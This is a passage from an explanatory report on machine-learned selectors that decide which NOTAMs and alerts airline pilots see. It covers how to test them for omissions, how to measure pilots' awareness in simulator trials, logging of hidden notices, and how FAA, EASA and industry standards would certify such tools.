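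| Planted notices of the other 25 kinds | 1,000 different packages per kind | No more than two omissions per kind |
| Paired cases | 1,000 pairs that differ only in arrival time, runway or alternate airport | The relevant version always appears |
| Faulty data | Missing updates, garbled hours and outdated runway lists | The selector shows the full list and a fault message |
| Replay | Past incidents kept out of training, including Air Canada 759 | Every notice the investigators considered important appears |
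| Hidden notices | 3,000 notices the selector hid, each from a different package | Experts judge none of them necessary |

If the selector omits no notices of a dangerous kind in 3,000 test cases, the upper bound on its omission rate for that kind is 1 in 1,000. Two omissions in 1,000 cases give an upper bound of about 0.6%. Requiring no omissions is strict, because a selector that omits only one notice in 10,000 would still fail a test of 3,000 cases about a quarter of the time. This is a good reason to use fixed rules for the dangerous kinds, which engineers can also check for every combination of closure hours, arrival time and airport role.

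Replay can reveal a kind of notice missing from both teams' lists, but only if it mattered in a past incident. Checking hidden notices can also reveal kinds that have not yet contributed to an incident. Even if no more than one hidden notice in 1,000 is needed, a briefing that hides 32 could lack a needed one on up to 3.2% of flights, or about one in 31. To lower that limit to one flight in 1,000, experts would have to check about 96,000 hidden notices without finding one that mattered.

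The team also runs an automated search that varies the wording, hours and order of notices to find ones the selector wrongly hides. If the ranker is small enough, engineers try to prove that certain combinations of fields always score above the cut-off. They repeat the calibration and tests whenever the airline retrains the ranker, opens routes with different hazards or receives notices in a new format. Each repeat uses new packages, because if developers keep correcting the selector against the same 3,000 cases, it will eventually pass them without becoming any safer in flight.

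## Testing pilots and selector together

Tests without pilots can measure how often a selector hides a needed notice, but not what happens next. The crew might find the notice in the full list, hear about the problem over the radio, or land without ever learning of it. To find out, researchers have to put pilots in a simulator, hide a notice they need and see whether they learn of the problem. They also need to measure what the pilots know, since a flight can end safely even if the crew missed something important.

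### Ways to measure awareness

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulator at a random moment, blank the displays and ask the pilot about the flight. They check the answers against the simulator's data. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the flight continues and the displays stay on during the questions. Researchers check and time the answers, assuming that pilots respond faster if they know the answer or where to find it.

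Both methods can cover all three levels of awareness. For a filter that selects notices, the questions might be:

| Level | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Perception | Which runways at the destination are closed? |
| Understanding | Which of the open runways are long enough for your landing weight? |
| Projection | If you hold for 20 minutes, will your planned runway still be open when you land? |

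With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), pilots rate themselves after the flight. Sanders (2026), in *Prioritizing Safety-Critical Information in the National Airspace System*, an FAA research plan, describes a version with nine items, each rated from 1 to 7. The score is

awareness = understanding + supply of attention − demand on attention

Supply includes concentration and spare mental capacity, and demand includes how complex and unstable the situation seemed.

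This formula can favour a filter that hides too much. To simplify, suppose pilots give one rating for each part. A pilot with the full display gives 5 for understanding, 5 for supply and 6 for demand, which produces a score of 4. A filtered display might cut demand to 3 and raise the score to 7, even if it has hidden the fact that a runway is closed. The pilot has no reason to rate understanding lower, because nothing seems to be missing.

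Eye tracking records where pilots look and for how long. It doesn't interrupt the flight, but people can "look but do not see", as Nguyen, Lim and colleagues warn in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018). Pilots also can't look at an item that isn't on the screen. In a trial of a filter, eye tracking is most useful for showing whether pilots still check other sources, such as the full list.

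The four methods could give conflicting results for the same pilot. If a filter has hidden a runway closure and the pilot hasn't noticed, the results would probably be:

| Method | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | A wrong answer about the runway | The pilot has to answer from memory |
| SPAM | A slow but correct answer | The question prompts the pilot to search |
| SART | A good rating | The display is undemanding |
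| Eye tracking | A normal scan of the screen | Nothing on the screen looks wrong |

Researchers can also have experts rate the pilots' behaviour, or infer awareness from how well they fly. Nguyen and colleagues note that an experienced person may perform well with poor awareness, while a novice may have good awareness and still perform badly. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied brain recordings as a way to measure awareness without freezing the task. They recorded electrical activity in 29 people and blood oxygen in 24; 18 people were in both groups. A brain signal might eventually indicate how aware a pilot is in general, but it is unlikely to show whether the pilot knows that a particular runway is closed.

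### How well the measures work

The main objections to SAGAT are that freezing the flight disrupts it and that the questions may test memory instead of awareness. A pilot who knows where to find the fuel figure may not remember it once the screens go blank. SPAM avoids the freeze, but answering questions still takes attention from flying. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the questions can direct people to the relevant information. This makes SPAM a poor way to test whether a pilot knows about something the filter withheld, because a question about runway closures may lead the pilot to look for a closure and find it.

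Endsley's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021) compared the two methods and found SAGAT more sensitive to differences between test conditions. Endsley developed SAGAT, so she is not a neutral judge. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which covers 14 earlier reviews and 38 measurement tools, also found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, but noted concerns about its ease of use. The evidence for most of the other tools was limited.

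Even a valid awareness score may predict performance poorly. Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. At that level, differences in awareness would account for about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the relationship as moderate.

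Awareness can be important even though the average is weak, because performance also depends on skill, procedures and luck, and a general score can miss the one fact that matters on a particular flight. The weak average is still a good reason to make the main result of a filter trial something pilots do, such as changing their plan because of the closure. SAGAT can then help explain why some of them didn't.

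### A trial with one item withheld

Designers often test new cockpit systems mainly on flights where everything works. Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, proposed adding unexpected conditions, because a system that succeeds in the laboratory may still fail in the field. Tests of an information filter should include cases where the filter omits information the pilot needs.

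Suppose researchers test the selector from the previous section, which shows eight of 40 notices. Each crew flies several uneventful flights with the same display. On the last flight, their planned runway will close shortly before they arrive. The researchers assign each crew at random to one of three groups:

- With the *full display*, the crew sees all 40 notices, including the closure.
- With the *filtered display*, the crew sees eight notices, including the closure.
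- With the *filtered display and an omission*, a routine notice replaces the closure, which is now in the hidden list, one tap away.

The closure is also in the airport's recorded information, so every crew has another way to discover it. The researchers count it as detected if, before the crew starts the descent, a pilot mentions it or the crew changes its plan. They set this deadline before the trial so they can't adjust it to suit the results. They ask SAGAT questions about runways only after the deadline, because an earlier question would alert the crew to the closure.

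Comparing the first two groups shows how much the filter helps when it works, and comparing the first and third shows how much harm an omission does. These two differences and the omission rate from tests without pilots allow a break-even calculation like the one for Skitka's monitoring aid.

An omission can cause harm because the closure is harder to find, because pilots who trust the filter search less, or both. To isolate the second cause, researchers could remove the closure from both the full and the filtered display, so that crews could find it only in the recorded information. If crews with the filter still missed it more often, they were probably searching less. The diversion experiment used this design.

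### Why the first omission is different

Once pilots discover that the filter has hidden something, they start looking for other omissions. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) measured this effect in *Predicting the unpredictable* by pooling 26 papers on simulations and flight tests in which pilots faced rare events, such as an aircraft on the runway or a wrong clearance. Pilots missed 48% of the first such events and 29% of later ones. For events outside the window, they missed 50% of the first and 23% of later ones.

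If researchers tested each pilot with four outside events to save money, the average at those rates would be (50 + 3 × 23)/4, or about 30%, which is far below the 50% for surprised pilots. A pilot in service who has never known the filter to fail is more like the pilots facing their first event, so each test pilot can provide only one clean observation.

Pilots who don't notice an omission may keep the same expectations, but retesting only these pilots could exaggerate the miss rate, because they may be less watchful than the rest. Even a failure in another system can make a later omission less surprising. In *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) call an event truly surprising if, for example, it comes on the last landing of a series without failures, and merely unexpected if something else has already failed.

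Later omissions are still worth testing as a separate condition, because they show how well pilots do once they are watching for omissions. Researchers should not average these results with those from the first omission.

### How many crews a trial needs

The size of the trial depends on how often crews would miss the closure with each display. Hooey and colleagues found that pilots missed 41% of events inside the cockpit, whether or not it was their first event. This is only a rough guide to the miss rate in the full-display group, because the study's events included warning lights and faulty clearances as well as written information.

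Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates with the full display and with the omission. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of observations needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The two terms in square brackets represent the random variation in each group. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of observations needed.

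An airline crew counts as one observation because one pilot may alert the other. In the table, 40% of crews are assumed to miss the closure with the full display.

| Miss rate with the omission | Crews per group | Pilots in all three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 2,310 |
| 60% | 95 | 570 |
| 70% | 40 | 240 |
| 80% | 20 | 120 |

A rise from 40% to 60% would be a serious effect, and detecting it reliably would take 570 pilots, or 95 crews in each of three groups. Comparing every pair of groups, with a correction for making three comparisons, would take about 126 crews per group. The formula is only approximate for small groups, so the number in the last row is probably somewhat too low.

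The 40% starting point is uncertain as well. Hooey and colleagues report that, across all events, pilots missed 39% of those inside the cockpit and 29% of those outside. Wickens and colleagues, in a paper from the same research project, report the opposite pattern, with 19% missed inside and 55% outside. If the true rate with the full display were 20%, the trial would still be large, because detecting a rise to 40% would take 79 crews per group.

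Sanders uses a different calculation for the FAA plan: 1.96² × 0.25/0.05², or about 384 people before a correction for small populations. A sample of that size is enough to estimate a single proportion, such as the proportion of controllers who consider a notice critical, to within 5 percentage points. The calculation does not show how many people are needed to compare two displays.

Several airlines could reach such numbers by adding the same scenario to recurrent training, the simulator sessions their pilots already attend. Pilots would have to keep the scenario secret, because anyone who had heard about the hidden closure would not be surprised by it.

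Computer models of attention are a cheaper way to screen designs. Wickens and colleagues used one that moves a simulated eye around the cockpit based on how noticeable, expected and valuable each piece of information is and how much effort it takes to look at it. The model counts an event as missed if the eye has not reached it within 7.5 seconds. Its predictions for six conditions had a correlation of 0.72 with the pooled results from real pilots, but with only six points, chance would produce a correlation that strong about one time in ten. The model also needs an event at some location for the eye to find, and there is no such event when the selector withholds a notice.

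### Practice, expectations and experience

Pilots improve as they get used to a simulator and a new display. If every crew used the full display first and the filter second, some of the filter's apparent benefit would come from practice. Researchers can reduce this effect by training everyone until performance levels off, and by varying the order when the same pilots try both displays. Varying the order doesn't help with the omission, because a crew that has already met the closure will expect it, so each crew in the trial above faces it only once.

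Pilots also know that simulator sessions usually involve problems. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots missed first and later cockpit events equally often partly because they are used to failures inside the cockpit, so the first one didn't really surprise them. Pilots in a trial may therefore check the filter more carefully than they would on an ordinary flight. A few uneventful flights make the omission less expected but can't reproduce years of reliable service. Having crews use the briefing tool for several weeks before the trial would bring conditions closer to normal.

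Other differences could make the simulator results too pessimistic. Many of the studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled used single pilots of small aircraft, and Hooey and colleagues thought two airline pilots would probably miss less. But the results could also be too optimistic, because every event in those studies was clearly visible, whereas omitted information is hard to notice.

A difference in experience between the groups can distort the comparison. To prevent this, researchers can sort crews by rank and flight hours, then randomly assign the crews in each category to displays. They also need enough captains and first officers to see whether the filter affects them differently. The diversion experiment provides little evidence about captains because nearly all its pilots were first officers.

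### What recent trials measured

The researchers who tested AIR-DA, the European assistant, collected much of the right data and also asked the pilots how much they trusted it. But CORDIS describes no situation in which the assistant withheld something the pilots needed. Even if all 21 pilots had faced an omission and half had missed it, the margin of error on that share would have been about 21 percentage points either way. Each pilot also flew every situation twice, so they had a good idea of what to expect the second time.

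FlightGlobal's account of the Stanford trial doesn't mention any withheld items either. The trial measured workload, decisions and fault diagnosis, which can all improve on average even if an occasional omission does serious harm.

Among the recent trials, only the diversion experiment tested what pilots do when information they need is missing. By the formula above, an experiment with groups of eight would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 40% to 80%.

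The FAA plan grew out of the NTSB's recommendation after the Air Canada incident at San Francisco. In its first simulations, researchers would vary the amount, relevance and timing of the information that air traffic controllers receive. They would also count how often controllers fail to act when required. Among the plan's variables, the closest to withholding information is delivering it too late to use. Sanders recommends including pilots, but limits the current plan to controllers because of funding and access.

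### Logging what the selector hides

No practical trial can reproduce every situation crews will meet in service, so an airline can learn more by recording what the selector hides on real flights. The Airbus A380 already keeps a similar record for its alerts.

For a learned selector, each log entry would need to include the original notice, the time, the model's version, the notice's score and the cut-off. It should also record whether the crew later opened the notice from the hidden list. Without the version and score, engineers may be unable to reproduce the selector's decision after the next update.

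An airline with 200 flights a day and 32 hidden notices per flight would add 6,400 entries a day, far too many for experts to read. They could concentrate on three groups:

- notices that crews opened from the hidden list;
- notices hidden on flights that ended in a diversion, an abandoned landing or a late change of runway;
- a random sample of all the others.

The first two groups are the most likely to contain omissions that mattered, but they are a biased sample, so engineers need the random sample to estimate how often the selector hides something important. The log can also reveal changing conditions, but only if it includes the information the selector hid. For example, if the selector suddenly starts hiding many more notices about satellite-navigation interference, engineers can check whether crews now need them.

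Incident reports add what a log can't record, such as what the pilots expected, how they discovered the omission and what they would have done differently. A single good report can reveal a kind of omission that nobody had considered. But pilots can report only the omissions they know about, and they are unlikely to report all of them.

Crews can report more omissions after a selector improves. Suppose a selector omits a needed notice on 200 flights a year. Crews discover 10% of these omissions and report a quarter of those, so the airline receives five reports. The airline then installs a version that omits needed notices on only 100 flights a year and shows how many notices it has hidden. If crews now discover 40% of the omissions and still report a quarter of those, the airline receives ten reports. An airline that judged the two versions by reports alone might go back to the worse one.

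## Certification and approval

A selector that does well in simulator trials still needs approval, and the evidence required depends on how it is installed. If a manufacturer builds it into an airliner, it has to meet the certification rules for the aircraft, while the same software on a tablet goes through a lighter process. Regulators wrote the current rules before machine-learning selectors existed, and most of the newer material on AI is still guidance, proposals and drafts.

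### The information a crew needs

14 CFR 25.1302, which the FAA adopted in 2013 for equipment installed in large aeroplanes, is the rule that comes closest to forbidding omissions of information. The current eCFR text, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires such equipment to give the crew the information "necessary to accomplish the defined tasks".

The information a crew is judged to need depends largely on how the applicant defines the crew's tasks, and information that matters only for an unlisted task is easy to overlook. For example, a manufacturer that lists "land on runway 28R" could argue that the crew doesn't need a notice about 28L. If the task is "identify runway 28R at night", the crew clearly needs the notice.

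The rule also requires information to be accessible in a way that suits its urgency, so a designer can put minor items, but not urgent ones, on a page that pilots have to open. The equipment's behaviour must be predictable, and the crew must be able to intervene. A fixed inhibit can meet the predictability requirement more easily than a learned ranker, whose order may change with an unusual combination of inputs. Pilots must also be aware of how their own actions affect the aircraft, where safety depends on it. The rule has no matching provision for the selector's actions, such as hiding a notice.

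Applicants can partly negotiate how much evidence they need to provide. FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the guidance on this rule, advises them to agree with the agency on which features need extra scrutiny, based on how novel a feature is, how complex it is for the crew, and how closely it depends on other systems. A machine-learned filter that combines data on aircraft faults, weather and notices would probably rate high on all three.

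Applicants may assume that pilots have been trained on the equipment, but that assumption is less reassuring for a filter than it sounds. The students in Skitka's experiment were warned that their monitoring aid could fail, and the warning did little to make them check.

### Severity, probability and software

Another rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires applicants to work out how each system could fail and how badly the failure would affect the aircraft. Failures with more severe effects must be less likely. The rule also requires warnings of unsafe conditions to enable the crew to take corrective action.

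Software does not wear out, so engineers do not normally assign a probability to a programming error. Instead, they follow DO-178C, the standard the FAA accepts for airborne software. Software whose failure would do more harm gets a higher level and must meet more of the standard's objectives. The table shows the usual starting level for each severity of failure. Engineers can sometimes justify a lower level for a component if other, independent components protect against its errors.

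| Severity | Effect | Highest probability per flight hour | DO-178C level and objectives | Code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work | No limit in the rule | D, 26 | No set amount |
| Major | Much smaller margins or much more work | 1 in 100,000 | C, 62 | Every statement |
| Hazardous | Very large loss of margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B, 69 | Also both outcomes of every decision |
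| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure | A, 71 | Also the separate effect of each condition in a decision |

### A withheld fire warning

Suppose that engine fires occur once in a million flight hours, and that a fire without a warning would be catastrophic. To keep that combination below one in a billion, the warning may fail in at most

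10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁶ = 1/1,000

of fires. By the 3/n bound, about 3,000 clean test cases would support that figure. But such a test does not replace the software objectives. Code that can suppress the warning would start at level A, with requirements, reviews and tests that cover every condition in every decision.

The rule against single points of failure is a further obstacle to certification. Airliners commonly have two fire-detection loops on each engine, so that one can fail without disabling the warning. If both loops feed one learned selector, a single error in the selector could block the warning from both. The simplest solution is to send the fire warning to the crew by a route that the selector cannot block.

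Intentionally inhibiting an alert is not a failure, so manufacturers justify it differently, by showing under the alerting rule, 14 CFR 25.1322, that the alert would be inappropriate or unnecessary at that moment.

### A withheld runway-closure notice

The severity of a missing closure notice is harder to settle. Air Canada 759 is evidence against rating it minor, even though the controller should not clear an aircraft to use a closed runway and the crew can also hear about the closure in the airport's recorded information. The flight's crew knew of a runway closure at one point but did not remember it, and descended to about 60 feet above the ground over a taxiway where airliners were waiting.

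Using a closed runway can also directly cause deaths. In October 2000, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 747 hit construction equipment while trying to take off from one at Taipei, and 83 people died. The crew had mistaken the closed runway for the one next to it, so the accident provides little evidence about missing notices, but it makes "minor" hard to defend as the worst plausible effect.

To see how much the classification matters, suppose that a closure notice is needed on one two-hour flight in 1,000. If the selector hides the notice, the crew fails to learn of the closure from any other source 5% of the time. To be cautious, assume that every such failure leads to the full effect of its class. The probability per flight hour is then

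0.001 × omission rate × 0.05 / 2

Setting this equal to each limit gives the highest omission rate that would meet that limit. The last column assumes that pilots come to trust the filter so much that they miss the closure elsewhere half the time.

| Severity assigned | Highest omission rate if crews miss the closure elsewhere 5% of the time | If they miss it 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 40% | 4% |
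| Hazardous | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Catastrophic | 0.004% | 0.0004% |

A selector could therefore hide 40% of the closure notices that crews need and still meet the numerical limit for a major failure. If the failure is classed as hazardous, the applicant would need about 750 trials without a failure to support the 0.4% limit, or about 7,500 if crews rely heavily on the filter. The applicant proposes both the failure class and the assumption about pilots' checking, and either can matter more than any improvement to the model.

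### Why tracing and coverage say little about a learned model

Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also measure which parts of the code the tests run. This works well for a fixed inhibit, because a requirement such as "hold back cautions above 80 knots during take-off" corresponds to a few lines of code, and an untested branch may reveal a missing test or code that no requirement covers.

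A learned ranker may have equally simple code. Suppose it multiplies each feature of a notice by a weight, adds the results and shows the notice if the total exceeds 1. An engineer tests it with two notices. The first reports that the destination runway is closed, and the ranker scores it 3 and shows it. The second reports a distant crane, and the ranker scores it 0 and hides it. These tests run every statement and both outcomes of the only decision, so coverage is 100% even by the level A measure. If training has given closures of parallel runways a weight of −2, the ranker will hide notices of them, but the coverage report will still show 100%.

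Tracing fails for a related reason, since no requirement states the correct value of one weight among millions. DO-178C does let engineers store numbers apart from the code and verify them separately, but that is useful for numbers like a fuel limit, whose correct value a requirement can state. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides by the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee preparing a standard for machine learning, describes the machine-developed part of the design as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

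Even in conventional software, tracing code to a requirement doesn't correct a bad requirement. The rule that discarded the A330's angle-of-attack readings below 60 knots could be traced, tested and fully covered, and still silence a correct stall warning. But an engineer can at least read a fixed rule's condition and ask when it would be wrong.

### Where a filter falls in EASA's levels

EASA, the European regulator, is furthest along in publishing material on AI. It sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) gives the four broad levels:

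- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with the user or a link to decisions.
- Level 1 helps people to gather information, analyse it or decide.
- Level 2 makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

Most cockpit filters belong in EASA's Level 1, which includes systems that augment what a person can do (1A) and systems that help a person decide (1B). A display that dims distant traffic would probably be 1A, while one that ranks diversion airports would be 1B.

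This classification fits a filter imperfectly. A selector that hides a notice makes an automatic decision about what the pilot sees, even though it leaves the flying to the pilot. This could support a Level 2 classification, but Level 2 assumes that a person oversees the decisions, and a pilot cannot oversee the hiding of a notice without some sign that the selector has hidden it. EASA warns in its paper that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

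EASA considers severity separately from a system's level when it decides how much assurance the system needs, because even a Level 1 filter can contribute to a fatal accident.

### Learning assurance and the operating domain

EASA (2024) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It is guidance for Level 1 and Level 2 systems that stop learning before approval, and it does not yet set definitive methods of compliance. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design.

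The main addition is *learning assurance*, which EASA defines as planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle data not used in training, and remain reliable when conditions vary.

If the developer of a briefing tool specifies 88% overall accuracy, learning assurance could support a model that omits a third of the relevant items. The Delft filters for air traffic controllers, for example, had similar accuracy but very different recall. With a requirement of 99.9% recall on each dangerous kind of notice, the developer would have to provide evidence about omissions.

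The *operational domain* is the set of conditions in which the whole system should work. The *operational design domain* describes those conditions in more detail for the part that contains the model, and guides the choice of training data. For a NOTAM selector, the design domain might list regions, notice formats, aircraft types and kinds of hazard. A selector trained before satellite-navigation interference became common on an airline's routes could be operating outside its domain, and monitoring might detect this.

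Defining such a domain is difficult in practice. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, proposes a method for doing so because developers lack further guidance. A domain described only by airport, aircraft and season would not show that the training data contained no closures of parallel runways.

*Explainability* means giving people understandable and reliable information, at the right time and level of detail, about how a model produces its results. EASA distinguishes explanations for pilots from the more technical ones that engineers and accident investigators need. A pilot using a filter may need an explanation of what it has left out. The message "These eight notices concern your runway" explains why those notices appear, but it doesn't help the pilot discover another relevant notice that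 the filter left out.

### Proposals that are not yet rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal sets general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The consultation closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA plans to extend the framework to generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A learned ranker could therefore fall within the first proposal, while a language model that summarises the notices would not be covered until the extension. EASA also says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal initially limits how critical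 an AI system may be and bars safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers would retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process.

According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone-information site 120magl, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is correct, a learned selector that could block the fire warning could not be approved under it. Whether a selector that could block the closure notice would be eligible would again depend on the severity assigned to that failure.

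A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas, such as aircraft certification and flight operations. EASA promised it for 2026 but had not published it as of September. The first proposal alone does not settle how an applicant would combine the AI specifications with the existing rules for a cockpit display.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that the draft also covers large language models and proposes credit for a "net safety benefit". A system that made operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic.

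That idea has a particular weakness when applied to filters, which, like Skitka's aid, might raise average performance and still do harm when they miss something. A filter could receive the credit for reducing workload on ordinary flights and then need less evidence about its rare omissions. Regulators could avoid this by measuring the filter's benefit separately from the harm its omissions cause.

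### The FAA and the industry standard

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency favours starting with lower-risk uses and relying on existing rules and industry standards. The roadmap does not bind applicants. In August 2025, the FAA held a technical meeting on machine learning, where the joint committee presented its draft.

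The committee belongs to SAE International, an American standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart. It began with a study of existing standards, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explained why they cannot reliably guide developers working on AI. The new standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324.

The August 2025 draft covers only supervised models that learn before they enter service. Developers could use it for functions up to level C, the starting level for a major failure. A NOTAM ranker classed as major would qualify, but one classed as hazardous would qualify only if the design justified a lower level. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance at set thresholds and acceptance of error. The acceptable rate of omissions therefore becomes a central question, which conventional software assurance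 avoids.

The first SAE ballot on ED-324 drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The standard does not cover human factors, which are the subject of a separate report that is also a draft and has the same target date.

The table sets out the nearest provision on omitted information in each text, or in EASA's public description of it.

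| Text | Force | Nearest provision |
|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1302 | Binding for installed equipment | Crews must have the information necessary for their defined tasks |
| 14 CFR 25.1309 | Binding for installed equipment | Crews must have warning of unsafe conditions |
| DO-178C | Accepted method | None, because it checks software against whatever requirements the applicant wrote |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Explainability covers how a model reaches its results, and the definition does not mention omitted items |
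| NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 3 | Proposals | EASA's announcements mention human factors or human-centred AI, but not omissions |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | No requirements for applicants |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Requirements on model performance, with human factors left to other work |

An applicant or regulator can still fill the gap by adding recall to the system's requirements. The existing rule on necessary information is a good reason to do so, at least for installed equipment.

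### How tablet applications reach the cockpit

Most briefing tools run on electronic flight bags, many of which are portable. A portable tablet is not installed equipment, so the certification rules above do not apply to its software in the same way. US airlines instead obtain FAA authorisation for their electronic flight bag programme. They must consider the device, the applications, training, updates and what pilots do if a tablet fails. Many private pilots in the US can use an application without formal approval.

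American and European regulators classify these applications by how an error could affect safety. Type A applications have no effect on safety if they malfunction or a pilot misuses them. Malfunction or misuse of a Type B application must have no more than a minor effect. An application that could cause a major failure condition therefore does not qualify for use on a portable tablet under this route. In Europe, Type B applications also may not replace or duplicate a system that other aviation rules require.

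The case for lighter rules is strong for many uses. Tablets replaced paper manuals, which were never certified as software, and a developer can correct a faulty application far sooner than a manufacturer can recertify an aircraft display. A tool that reorders notices but keeps the full list may well be safer than a 27-page package with a relevant notice on page 8. Requiring the same evidence for it as for an aircraft display could leave pilots with the worse format for years.

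Classifying an error as "minor" usually assumes that pilots will catch it. In October 2004, an MK Airlines Boeing 747 freighter crashed on take-off from Halifax, Canada, killing all seven people aboard. Investigators concluded that the crew had probably calculated the take-off speeds and thrust on a laptop using the weight from the previous flight. The crew had every opportunity to notice the wrong weight, and a notice missing from an automated summary would be harder to catch.

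The light approval process is harder to defend when a trained model selects what pilots see, because an update can change what the model hides without changing how the screen looks. An airline that approved one version has little evidence about the next unless it repeats the tests. A reasonable compromise would be to match the evidence required to what the application does with information. A search tool or a reordered list could keep the current approval process, while software that removes notices would need measured recall (the share of relevant notices it keeps), fixed rules for known dangers and a new test after each retraining.

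### Unions, manufacturers and the second pilot

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, accepts AI that supports analysis but wants people to remain the only decision-makers. In statements to Halldale, it calls for AI to meet the same certification standards as any other aircraft system and rejects "black box" systems in safety-critical roles. It also warns that AI at the edge of its design domain may stop giving answers or fabricate them without alerting the user.

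The use of pilots' data is a more practical dispute. The association wants companies to use it only with pilots' collective consent and never to punish pilots. Developers need records of which hidden notices crews later opened, but the same records could show who failed to open one. Without such protection, pilots may resist the logging that would reveal the selector's omissions.

Manufacturers have helped shape the new standard, and the EUROCAE group's two chairs come from Airbus and Thales. Matthew George, chief executive of Merlin Labs, an American company developing an AI pilot, made a broader safety argument in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026), saying that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. That figure leaves out the accidents pilots prevent. In its 2013 guidance, the FAA says crews contribute to safety because they can assess changing conditions and make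 reasoned decisions.

George wants AI to work alongside pilots and says passenger flights without pilots are still far away. Airbus has gone beyond assistance in its research with Cathay Pacific on long A350 flights in which one pilot would be alone at the controls during cruise while the other rested. Supporters expect better-rested crews and lower costs. In 2025, EASA published research concluding that, with current cockpits, such flights could not be shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls.

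The Air Line Pilots Association, which represents more than 79,000 pilots in the US and Canada, opposes removing the second pilot. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, told CNN that the most important safety feature "will always be two well-trained and rested pilots on the flightdeck".

If two pilots search independently and each would miss a hidden runway closure half the time, both will miss it 25% of the time. If both read the same filtered list and check nothing else, that figure rises towards 50%. This weakens the union's case for two pilots when one filter supplies the whole cockpit, but it does not favour flying with one, because a lone pilot would have nobody to ask about a runway missing from the list.
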